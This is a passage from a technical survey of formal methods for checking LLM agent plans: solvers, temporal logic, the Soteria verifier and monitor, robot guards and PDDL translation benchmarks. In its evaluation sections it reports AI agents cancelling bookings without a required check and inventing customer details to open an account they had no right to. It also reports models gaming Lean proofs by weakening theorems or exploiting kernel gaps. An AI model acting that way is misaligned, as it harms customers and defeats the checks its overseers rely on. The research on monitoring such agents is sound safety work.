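| Language model not told the reasons for the conflict | 63.7% |
| No solver to check the changed request | 25.2% |

Checking each changed request with the solver and retrying when it was still impossible helped much more than the unsat cores did. With twenty rounds, the full system reached 81.6%, and 91.7% on a second set of 12 requests. Users who would not change their budget were the hardest to satisfy.

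Z3 returns only plans that satisfy the formula, but some of these plans did not satisfy the request. On the 1,000 test requests, the version with Claude delivered 954 plans, of which 939 passed the benchmark's checks. The other 15 met the constraints in the code but not all the benchmark's requirements. A separate task, in which the solver had to pick ten different blocks with the highest total score, shows how this can happen. In 2 of 25 cases, the language model omitted the constraint that the blocks be different, so Z3 found the optimal answer to the incomplete formula by picking the same high-scoring blocks several times.

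Later work has broadened the approach and found more of its weaknesses. *Planning Anything with Rigor*, later in 2024, aimed at planning problems in general. *TriFlow* (2025), a system of several cooperating agents, reached 91.1% on the 180-request TravelPlanner set with GPT-4o, slightly below the 93.3% that Hao and colleagues reached. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added a one-sentence constraint to standard planning tasks, such as that no stack may be more than one block high. Four reasoning models wrote plans directly or translated the tasks into formal languages, including code for Z3. The added constraint roughly halved the share of correct plans.

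The benchmarks also leave out route planning. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route planner, points out that TravelPlanner and similar tests take travel times from a table. A system can therefore get a perfect score without working out any routes.

A solver can still help newer language models. The strongest model in *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at a very high effort setting, met 92% of the individual requirements on average, but met every requirement in only 63% of the tasks. A solver that works correctly never returns a plan that violates a constraint in the formula, so any remaining errors come from the formula or its data.

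### Every environment within stated bounds

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies the search for violations to drone missions. It fixes the drone's policy, the rule by which the drone chooses its next move, and lets the solver choose the environment. The drone moves on a three-dimensional grid. It normally heads for its destination, but climbs when an obstacle is in the way and steps sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. Each move uses some battery. The environment contains one to four box-shaped obstacles and one to four rectangular no-fly zones, whose positions and sizes are bounded variables.

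Write θ for an environment and X for the sequence of states the drone passes through. Z3 looks for a solution to

∃θ ∃X: Run(X,θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X,θ)

Run(X,θ) means that the drone follows its policy in environment θ. The requirement Φ is that it stays out of obstacles and no-fly zones, keeps within its altitude and battery limits, and lands at the destination within K steps. Any solution is an environment in which the mission fails. If there is none, the mission succeeds in every environment within the limits set for θ. Within the ranges that Ul Ain and colleagues give for environments they call safe, two obstacles and two no-fly zones can have about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations of positions and sizes, too many to simulate one by one.

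The limit of K steps is less of a problem here than in the search for a plan. Φ requires the drone to land within K steps, and a landed drone stays where it is, so a result that a formula is unsatisfiable covers the whole flight.

Ul Ain and colleagues used grids from 25 to 125 cells on a side and limited each query to ten minutes. On the grid with 100 cells on a side, all 3,643 queries about safe environments were unsatisfiable, and all 3,526 about "risky" ones produced a counterexample. Across all grids, three queries timed out, and the slowest of the rest took about 16 seconds.

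These results show that the method is fast, but the questions were rather easy. The safe ranges keep obstacles away from the drone's normal path, while the risky ones put them on or near it. In the safe example mission, every obstacle and no-fly zone lies at y = 38 or beyond and the drone never goes past y = 28, so the map alone shows that the mission is safe. A better test would use environments where only some obstacle placements are harmless.

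The model also checks safety only at the grid points that the drone visits, so it can't detect a collision on the way from one point to the next. In the same example, consecutive positions in the list are up to 12 cells apart, although the definitions allow only one cell per move. Perhaps the list is incomplete, or the formula that Z3 solved was coarser than the one described. The model also leaves out moving obstacles and wind.

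### Limits of the solver

A formula of this kind also covers only the objects encoded in it. The result for two containers doesn't carry over to three, so the engineer has to build a new formula, and formulas grow quickly. With 100 containers, 50 places and 200 steps, the storeroom formula would have just over a million location variables, plus 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 variables for possible moves at each step. Rintanen describes an encoding that records the container, origin and destination separately, which reduces the move variables to 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 per step.

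A solver will always reach an answer for a propositional formula, given enough time and memory. But engineers can also give an SMT solver some kinds of constraint that are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Multiplication of unbounded integers is one example, and statements about all integers can be another. The constraints printed by Jha and colleagues refer to all integers because the code identifies blocks by number, though the problems contain only a handful of blocks. Listing the blocks would have kept the formula finite.

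Z3 can return "unknown" or run until someone stops it, and neither outcome is evidence that a plan is safe or that no plan exists. In the travel study, 1.3% of requests ran past the 30-minute limit. A program that treats "no counterexample found" as a pass must therefore distinguish an unsatisfiable formula from a search that ran out of time.

How much people have to trust the solver depends on its answer. If it returns a plan, a validator can replay the plan against the original domain description, which guards against errors in the solver and in the translation to a formula. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no plan to replay. Some solvers can write a proof that a smaller program checks, but this proof covers only the formula, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the translation. Wang and Abdulaziz avoided this problem for their certificates by also proving their translation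 correct.

Finding a plan that works in every environment is harder than testing a fixed one. The solver has to determine whether there is a sequence of moves that succeeds for all environments, and this combination of "there is" and "for all" goes beyond an ordinary satisfiability problem. Rintanen uses quantified formulas for it, which need other solvers. Sometimes no fixed sequence works in every environment. When c3 may already be in either cabinet, any sequence that moves the acid to k1 or k2 fails if c3 is in that cabinet. A worker who looks into the cabinets first can always choose the right one, but then the plan has to branch on what she sees.

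## Proving properties of plans that branch, and enforcing them during execution

The storeroom plan works wherever c3, the extra container with a base, is at the start, as long as the worker first looks into one cabinet, k1. If she finds a base there, she puts the acid c1 into k2 and the base c2 into k1. Otherwise she puts c1 into k1 and c2 into k2.

| c3 starts | She finds in k1 | c1 (acid) goes to | c2 (base) goes to | Final contents of k1 and k2 |
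|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the dock | nothing | k1 | k2 | acid; base |
| in k1 | a base | k2 | k1 | two bases; acid |
| in k2 | nothing | k1 | k2 | acid; two bases |

LLM agents often need such branches. They call tools, which are functions in other software that do things like look up or cancel a booking, and the result of one call determines what the next should be. They may also have to loop, for example to process every item in an order. A validator can replay one run of such a plan, but a proof has to cover every run the plan allows.

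### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds now and in every later state, and F φ means that φ holds now or in some later state. X φ means that φ holds in the next state, and φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds until then.

If mixed(k1) means that k1 contains both an acid and a base, the safety rule for that cabinet is

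G ¬mixed(k1)

A second rule could require the worker to shut the cabinet again whenever she has opened it. This needs a new predicate, open(k1):

G (open(k1) → F ¬open(k1))

The first rule, against mixing acid and base, is a safety property. A run breaks it at a specific moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. The second rule, that the worker must shut the cabinet, is a liveness property. It can't be declared broken before the run ends, because the worker may still shut the cabinet. A program that monitors the run can block a move that would mix acid and base, but when the worker fails to shut the cabinet, there is no move to block.

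LTL originally described runs that never end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* uses a version of LTL for finite runs to define the safety of a plan. In this version, F means "before the plan ends".

### Exploring every state

A model checker tests such a formula on a graph of states called a Kripke structure. The graph has one or more starting states, arrows for the possible steps, and a label on each state that lists the facts true in it. For the branching plan, each state must also record how far the worker has got. Each of the three starting states begins a run of four states: the start, one after the look, and one after each of the two moves. The model checker visits all twelve states and finds no mixed cabinet.

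Model checking can, in principle, handle plans with loops. Suppose the worker opens k1, finds the door of k2 jammed, and keeps trying it. Her run can go on forever, but the graph is still finite because she returns to the same states. The model checker records the states it has visited and stops when it finds no new ones. Its result therefore covers runs of any length, while a solver given a formula for a fixed number of steps checks only that many. In this example, the model checker would report a violation of the second rule, because the graph contains a cycle in which k1 stays open.

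The main obstacle is the size of the graph, which can double with each additional fact. Checking a rule enlarges the graph further. The model checker turns the rule's formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks what the rule still requires during the run, and must then explore combinations of plan state and automaton state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that the combined graph can be exponentially larger than the original, which rules out formal verification for many systems that have long runs or a large number of variables. Some model checkers therefore offer a bounded mode, which builds the same kind of formula as a planning solver and looks for a violation within *k* steps.

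### Language models that write the rules and the graph

Few people can write temporal logic, so *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to write it for everyday tasks such as cooking a dinner or arranging a week's appointments. GPT-4 drafts a plan and extracts the rules from the user's request. It fits each rule into one of six kinds of template, such as "fixed time" or "sequential order", then translates it into LTL and from there into the input language of the model checker PRISM. The user reads each rule in English and ticks the ones that are right. GPT-4 also translates the plan for PRISM, which reports any broken rules so that GPT-4 can revise the plan. If the plan still breaks a rule after three attempts, the user has to step in.

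A slider sets how strictly each rule applies. At 100%, a plan must obey the rule. At lower settings, the system sometimes leaves the rule out of the check, so a plan judged "valid" may still break it.

In the paper's main example, a family counsellor has to escort three people from a waiting room to another room, one at a time. The second person must not be alone with the first or the third. After several failed plans, the user relaxes a rule so that the counsellor can perhaps take two people at once. This was unnecessary, because the problem is the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, which has a solution with seven walks that keeps every rule. The model checker had shown that particular plans were wrong, which is no evidence that a correct one doesn't exist.

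Twelve people tried VeriPlan. Each worked through two of three scenarios with the full system, with one of its features missing, and with GPT-4 alone. They rated the full system's plans as better and were more satisfied with it. The ratings measure what people thought of the plans, not how many were correct.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, did measure correctness. They took valid and invalid plans, written in English, from the planning benchmark PlanBench and gave them to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Given one worked example, the models had to write a state graph for the model checker NuSMV and an LTL formula for the goal. For comparison, the models also judged the plans directly.

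| | GPT-5 with NuSMV | GPT-5 alone | GPT-4o with NuSMV | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 6.9% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |
| Correct verdicts among the rest | 95.9% | 99.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| F1 score among the rest | 96.3% | 99.7% | 51.5% | 80.0% |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the system accepts. GPT-5 scored 96.3% with the model checker NuSMV, but GPT-5 alone made fewer mistakes and took a third of the time. If runs that gave no verdict count as failures, the share of correct verdicts with NuSMV falls to about 89%.

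NuSMV's verdict is a guarantee about the graph that GPT-5 wrote, and in some cases the graph passed even though it didn't fully reflect the plan. The goal formula, F goal, was also too weak. It is true if the goal holds at any time, so a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it would pass. A person can fix both problems by reading the graph and the formula, but nobody read them here before the verdict. If a plan is already in PDDL, a validator can check it without a translation.

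### Soteria: a proof before the first tool call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps people in the translation step and makes the agent write its plan in a formal language from the start. It is meant for agents that work under written policies, such as an airline's cancellation rules.

The preparation takes place once for each domain. A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools, and drafts two kinds of statement. A tool contract consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification restricts the sequence of calls. One of them forbids the agent to cancel a reservation unless it has checked that none of the flights has departed:

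for every call *c* to Cancel-Resv there is an earlier call *d* to No-Flown, with the same reservation number, that returned true

Other specifications restrict where data can come from. For example, the amount of a refund has to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make one up. People then compare the draft specifications with the policy clause by clause, correct them and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

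When a customer makes a request, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose arrows each carry at most one action and may carry a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can take that arrow. In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the first draft of the plan is roughly this:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)               then CHECK_AGE
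CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24 then DO_CANCEL, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)     then DONE
```

Soteria now works out, for each state *s* of this graph, a formula Σ(s) that covers all the values the plan's variables can have there. At the start Σ contains only what the plan assumes about its inputs. Each arrow adds its guard and the postcondition of the tool it calls. Where several arrows meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". The formulas give rise to three kinds of proof obligation:

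| Obligation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every call satisfies its precondition *P* | Σ(s) ∧ g → P | Cancel-Resv gets permissible inputs |
| The plan never gets stuck | Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ | Every value of hrs is either at most 24 or above 24 |
| Every finished run obeys the policy | Each specification holds at every final state | No-Flown comes before Cancel-Resv |

For the second kind, Soteria also checks that each state is reachable. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a reservation made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the plan without a next step, and this obligation would fail.

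The third kind needs a record of the run. Soteria adds one that exists only inside the proof. This record contains a number for each step, the inputs and results of the calls, and the origin of each variable's value. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, tries to prove all the obligations. On the path to DONE, the record contains one call to Cancel-Resv and none to No-Flown, so the proof fails. The planner receives the name of the violated specification and inserts the missing check. It can revise a plan up to eight times.

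Long plans are harder for Dafny to verify, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for common procedures, each with its own contract and already proved. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the larger plan's proof uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test on the airline benchmark, Soteria produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with this library and in 38 of 60 without it.

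The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. It would still succeed if No-Flown wrongly returned true for a flight that left this morning. The proof also assumes that wherever the plan leaves a decision to a language model, the model's answer meets a stated condition, which Soteria tests during execution. The graph must have no cycles, so the proof doesn't cover plans that return to an earlier state.

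### The monitor

The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and it may not follow the plan. Some plans also begin execution with obligations that Dafny could not prove. Soteria therefore checks every call during execution. A monitor adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far and evaluates the specifications on that list. All the values are known at this point, so the check needs no solver and takes hardly any time. If the agent tries to cancel before it has checked for departed flights, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason. The agent can also see the remaining steps of the plan, which give it a permitted way to continue.

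After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. A mismatch means that the contract was wrong, so Soteria stops the run. (Monitors that test a whole domain model in this way belong to a later section.)

The monitor cannot prevent every violation. One benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it has written. This is a liveness property, so the monitor can detect a violation only at the end of the run. The proof is more useful here because it shows before execution that every path through the plan includes reading the files back. Rules that depend on the result of a call pose a similar problem, because the monitor can check the result only after the call has taken effect.

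By default, the agent may make calls that are not in the plan, such as looking up a second reservation when the customer asks about it, if they break no rule. A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan. It needs a full proof but no policy monitor.

### No violations, by which standard?

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline's customer service, 114 from a retailer's, and 43 longer computer tasks from a benchmark called Toolathlon. They compared it with the same models without any safeguard and with three existing systems. In one system, a language model judges each call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, apply formal rules to each call but have no verified plan. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a specification, first for the best of these alternatives and then for Soteria.

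| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model violated a specification on any task. The alternatives had between 5 and 42 violations for each model and benchmark.

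The monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that define a violation, which makes the count of zero violations less remarkable. The monitor was also mostly responsible for that result. When He and colleagues switched it off but kept the proofs and sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini committed 22. While auditing the results, they also corrected specifications that misstated the policy and added missing ones, so the formulas partly reflect what they learned from the results.

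In one case from the airline benchmark, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini, running without a safeguard, upgraded one of them to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both without checking whether any flights had departed. The benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria would have blocked the cancellations until the agent had made that check. But its formula on who may cancel accepts any business-class reservation, so that formula alone would not stop an agent from upgrading a reservation in order to cancel it.

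The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, since they are measured by the benchmarks' own criteria, but some are less certain than others. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference well within the uncertainty. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a safeguard, if violations are ignored, and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the planner writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it more than halved the cost.

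### Programs that solve every instance

Loops, which Soteria rejects, usually require a proof by induction. For example, a storeroom program might pick up containers from the dock until none are left, putting each acid in k1 and everything else in k2. If both cabinets start empty and no container is both an acid and a base, k1 never receives a base and k2 never receives an acid, so the rule holds after every move. Each move also leaves one fewer container at the dock, so the program finishes. This proof works for any finite number of containers.

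Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol produce arguments of this kind for 12 domains, in the language of the theorem prover Lean. A conventional program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean, so no language model can distort it. The language model then turns an outlined strategy into a Lean program, which must solve six small tasks with solutions that VAL accepts. Then it writes the proof. It managed this in a few attempts for seven domains. For six others, it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go, so Stein and colleagues had it sketch the proof as a series of lemmas and repair them one by one. That worked for five of them. For the sixth, a transport domain, the model wrote a program that solved every test task but did not complete a proof. The successful runs took between 9 and 54 minutes.

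Language models that write Lean sometimes get a proof accepted without proving the intended theorem. They may weaken the theorem, add a convenient axiom, or exploit a gap that lets a proof bypass Lean's kernel. Stein and colleagues therefore reject any code that changes Lean's notation. They also check that the theorem is worded exactly as prescribed and that its proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and they have a separate checker recheck the entire finished file.

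None of these checks applies to the user's constraints on valid instances. If those constraints contradicted each other, the theorem would be true of any program, even a useless one. The theorem also doesn't cover separate safety rules, such as the one about acids and bases.

### When the plan is a neural network

Many robots follow a neural policy, a trained network that maps the current state to an action. The network consists of thousands or millions of numbers, so nobody can prove its properties by reading them.

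The more mature methods, according to Marzari and colleagues, check a single decision. Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network faces an obstacle. The engineer describes all the sensor readings that could occur, allowing for noise, and a program tests whether any of them makes the network choose "forward". The program can search for such a reading with a solver, or calculate limits within which the network's outputs must lie. If those limits rule out "forward", the network is safe for the whole set of readings. If they don't, they may be too loose, so the program splits the set into smaller parts and tries again. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially.

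A policy can pass this test in every situation and still crash later, for instance by steering around each obstacle into a dead end. To rule that out, the check has to include a model of how the environment responds. Predicate abstraction makes this manageable by treating many states as one, and *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted it to neural policies.

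For example, a cart starts at 0 on a rail with positions from 0 to 100 and must not pass 90. Its learned policy advances it by five at every position up to 80 and stops it between 81 and 85, but would advance it again from 86 onwards. The method begins with two groups of positions, those up to 90 and those above. For each pair of groups, an SMT solver checks whether the policy ever moves the cart from the first to the second. It finds that the policy would move the cart from 88 to 93.

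This is a false alarm, because the cart never gets to 88. Splitting the first group at 85 removes it. From any position up to 85, the policy either stops the cart or takes it no further than 85, so the cart can never leave that group. This proves the policy safe, even though it behaves strangely at positions the cart never reaches.

The 2022 version required the user to supply the conditions that define the groups, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the refinement, using each false alarm to find the next split. In its experiments, which also tested a leading model checker, only this approach proved any policies safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann)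 later extended the method to systems in which actions have random outcomes.

All this requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. The 2023 method also assumes a fixed list of actions, whole-number quantities within known limits, and a simple type of network. Language models are far from meeting these assumptions, which is a good reason to check the plans they write and the calls they make rather than the networks themselves.

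### Guards for robots

The Safety Chip, which Ziyi Yang and colleagues presented in 2023, sits between a language-model planner and a robot, much as Soteria's monitor sits between an agent and its tools. It starts with rules in English, such as a ban on entering a certain room. A language model translates the rules into LTL, and a person confirms the translation. The system then turns the formulas into an automaton, which it updates as the robot acts. If the planner proposes an action that would break a rule, the system removes the action and explains why, so that the planner can try something else.

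Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard in 2025 to guard against hostile users who might talk a robot's language model into something dangerous. RoboGuard has a second language model that these users cannot prompt. It combines general rules, such as not harming people, with a map of the objects and people around the robot, and writes LTL formulas for the current situation. Another program then searches for a plan that satisfies these formulas while staying as close as possible to the robot's original plan. The protection depends on the map, because formulas about people don't protect a person whom the map records as an object.

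### What blocking costs

Guards of this general type can prevent a good deal of harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which monitoring cut a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. But a guard that only blocks actions leaves the task unfinished, and the agent has to find another way to complete it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do this in 2,970 trials on airline and retail tasks. The tasks came from an earlier version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used, and the agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some trials the agent acted directly, and in others a verifier, which was the same language model with different instructions, checked each action and could reject it. With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents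 completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely.

| | Airline: completed | Airline: completed safely | Retail: completed | Retail: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no verifier | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, verifier with policy | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, no verifier | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, verifier with policy | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

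Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and overall completion barely changed when Sah and colleagues added one, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that blocking ruined the tasks. Trials in which the verifier rejected something but nothing else went wrong succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for trials without any rejection or error. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the whole finding as very low because it rests on a single study.

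Most of the unsafe retail runs resulted from invented customer details. When a customer hesitated to give his details, GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account it had no right to open. An audit found invented data like this in 93.7% of the model's retail runs. This is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94.1% of violations, unless the 94.1% leaves out most of the inventions that the verifier failed to recognise.

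Soteria's results can't be compared directly with those of the other study, which they appear to contradict, because He and colleagues used stronger models and a different list of violations. Even without a safeguard, GPT-5.4-mini completed 20.2% of their retail tasks safely and Opus 46.5%. Comparisons within the Soteria study are more useful. AgentSpec, which blocks calls but offers no plan, lowered Opus's safe completion from 46.5% to 37.7% on retail tasks and raised it from 52% to 56% on airline tasks. Soteria raised it to 90.4% on retail tasks and 88% on airline tasks. So the plan, or the plan together with the monitor, probably accounts for most of the improvement. Testing Soteria's monitor without a plan would confirm or refute this, but He and colleagues don't report such a test.

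Much of that improvement came from Opus completing more tasks and had little to do with avoiding danger. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human colleague. It made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one. The plan specified which change to make and when.

To catch invented data, Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check that every identifier in a call has appeared earlier in the session. Soteria's data-origin specifications do something similar for values that should come from another tool. But John Doe's name and postcode should have come from the customer, so a check can catch them only if it also covers what the customer typed.

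## Where the axioms come from

The rules that Soteria enforces began as an airline's policy in ordinary English. Somebody had to turn the policy into logic, a step called formalisation, and language models now do much of this work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), for example, describes a system that translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules.

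### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose the storeroom's safety officer writes, "Put on gloves before you open a cabinet with acid in it." Let *opens* be true at any moment when the worker opens such a cabinet, *dons* when she puts gloves on, and *wearing* for as long as she has them on. A translator who reads "before" as the order of two events may write

A: ¬opens U dons

Under A, she opens no acid cabinet until she has put gloves on. A translator who thinks about what the gloves are for may write

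B: G (opens → wearing)

Under B, she has gloves on whenever she opens an acid cabinet. The two formulas give different verdicts on some quite ordinary runs:

| What the worker does | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Puts on gloves, then opens an acid cabinet | accept | accept |
| Opens an acid cabinet with bare hands | reject | reject |
| Puts on gloves, takes them off, then opens an acid cabinet | accept | reject |
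| Arrives with gloves on and opens an acid cabinet | reject | accept |
| Never touches the gloves or a cabinet | reject | accept |

The officer surely wants formula B's verdicts. Formula A is too weak in the third row and too strong in the last two. It rejects the last run because U requires *dons* to happen at some point, which is easy to forget when reading U as "until".

B still leaves some points undecided. It lets the worker take the gloves off while the cabinet is open, because *opens* covers only the moment of opening. Neither formula specifies whether cotton gloves count, or whether a cabinet with a dried-up spill has "acid in it". The translator has to decide these points or ask the officer, and nobody can tell from the finished formula which ones the translator considered.

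### Parsing, solving and meaning

A translation into PDDL can go wrong in three ways. It may break the grammar, so no program can read it. It may parse but have no solution, even though the task in the text has one. Or the planner may solve it, but the task it solves is not the one in the text. For example, if the officer wants both containers off the dock and the translated goal includes only c1, a planner solves the problem in one move and VAL accepts the plan.

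*Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues first posted in July 2024, tests for all three failures. It pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct problem files from three standard domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The language models received a description and the correct domain file, and had to write the problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on such pairs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* takes from these two scores its finding that between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct.

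To measure meaning, Zuo and colleagues check whether two files describe the same task, even if they state it differently. With two blocks, one file may give the goal as "b1 is on b2", while another adds that b2 is on the table, b1 has nothing on top and the robot's hand is empty. The goals are equivalent because the added facts hold in every reachable state in which b1 is on b2. The researchers' checker first adds to each goal every fact that holds in all reachable states satisfying that goal. It then turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, and looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. If the task description leaves open which blocks should form a tower, the checker accepts any choice.

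Completing the goals is the hard part, because showing that a fact holds in every reachable goal state means showing that no plan reaches a goal state without it. This is an unsolvability question like those of Eriksson and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues avoided it by writing separate rules for each of their three domains, so the test doesn't work in another domain until someone writes rules for it.

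The low scores partly reflect a formal error. The language models often declared types for the objects although the domain file had none, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this. A file with that error may still describe every block's position correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also reads too much into the scores when it uses them to warn about domain models with wrong preconditions and effects. The warning is sound, but Planetarium supplied correct preconditions and effects in every task.

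### What newer models get right

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, from a workshop at the 2026 planning conference ICAPS) tested newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium tasks. Each model had up to three attempts at each task. After each attempt, the system ran a parser, a check against the domain file's vocabulary, a planner and VAL. A language model critic also compared the file with the text. The table shows the newer models' results without worked examples beside the original result for GPT-4o, which had one attempt at each task in the full test set.

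| Model | Parsed | Solvable | Right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repeated attempts explain little of this progress, since 93.2% of GPT-5.5's first drafts and 96.7% of Opus's were correct. The prompt may have helped, because it included an instruction to follow the domain file's typing rules. Sixty correct answers out of 60 are also compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The descriptions are easier to translate than what a safety officer would write, because they come from templates that closely follow the structure of the files. So the 24.8% figure is out of date for strong models on this benchmark, but the new scores are weak evidence of how well those models would translate ordinary prose.

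They also don't settle how well the models handle durations and quantities. On 60 tasks of that kind, the system accepted between 93% and 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. The matching test here allows only for renamed objects, so a correct file can fail it. The true share of correct files could be almost anywhere between the match rate and the acceptance rate.

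The language-model critic was supposed to catch files that are solvable but unfaithful. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, their judgments matched the critic's on 13, about as many as if it had guessed at random. It had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The audited critic was probably GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do better.

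### Repairing until a plan exists

A system in normal use has no reference file, so it usually repairs what it can test, which is whether the generated file parses and whether the planner can solve it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built such a system in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (June 2026), using models they had first trained on correct files. When the parser or the planner fails, the system turns the error messages into instructions for a small edit, and the model tries again, up to five times. The table gives the share of 1,000 test tasks, from 13 domains, in which the planner's result for the generated file agreed with its result for the reference file. For tasks with a solution, agreement means the two plans had similar lengths and actions.

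| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, with repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.6% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.9% | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.3% | 30.5% | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement in the first three models came from training. In the fourth, training made results worse, and the loop roughly reversed the decline. The loop's small effect on the other models is expected, because a file that parses and has a solution never triggers a repair, even if it describes the wrong task.

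The loop could also introduce errors. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a delivery problem has no solution because the model left out the connection between two places, and the loop adds it. That repair is right if the text mentions a road, but if there is no road, the delivery is impossible, and a loop that edits the file until a plan exists may invent a road. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the meaning of the task, but the test can't show whether the model follows it when a task is impossible, since all 1,000 test tasks have a solution.

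In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) had open models write both the domain file and the problem file. To test whether the files had the right meaning, they used a planner to find a plan with the generated files and VAL to replay that plan in the reference files. Their best method, which included rounds of revision, cut Qwen-3 32B's syntax errors in Blocksworld by 97% and its semantic errors by 47%. With the plainest prompt, only 7% of the model's answers were right, so if the 47% reduction is measured from that baseline, about half the answers were still wrong.

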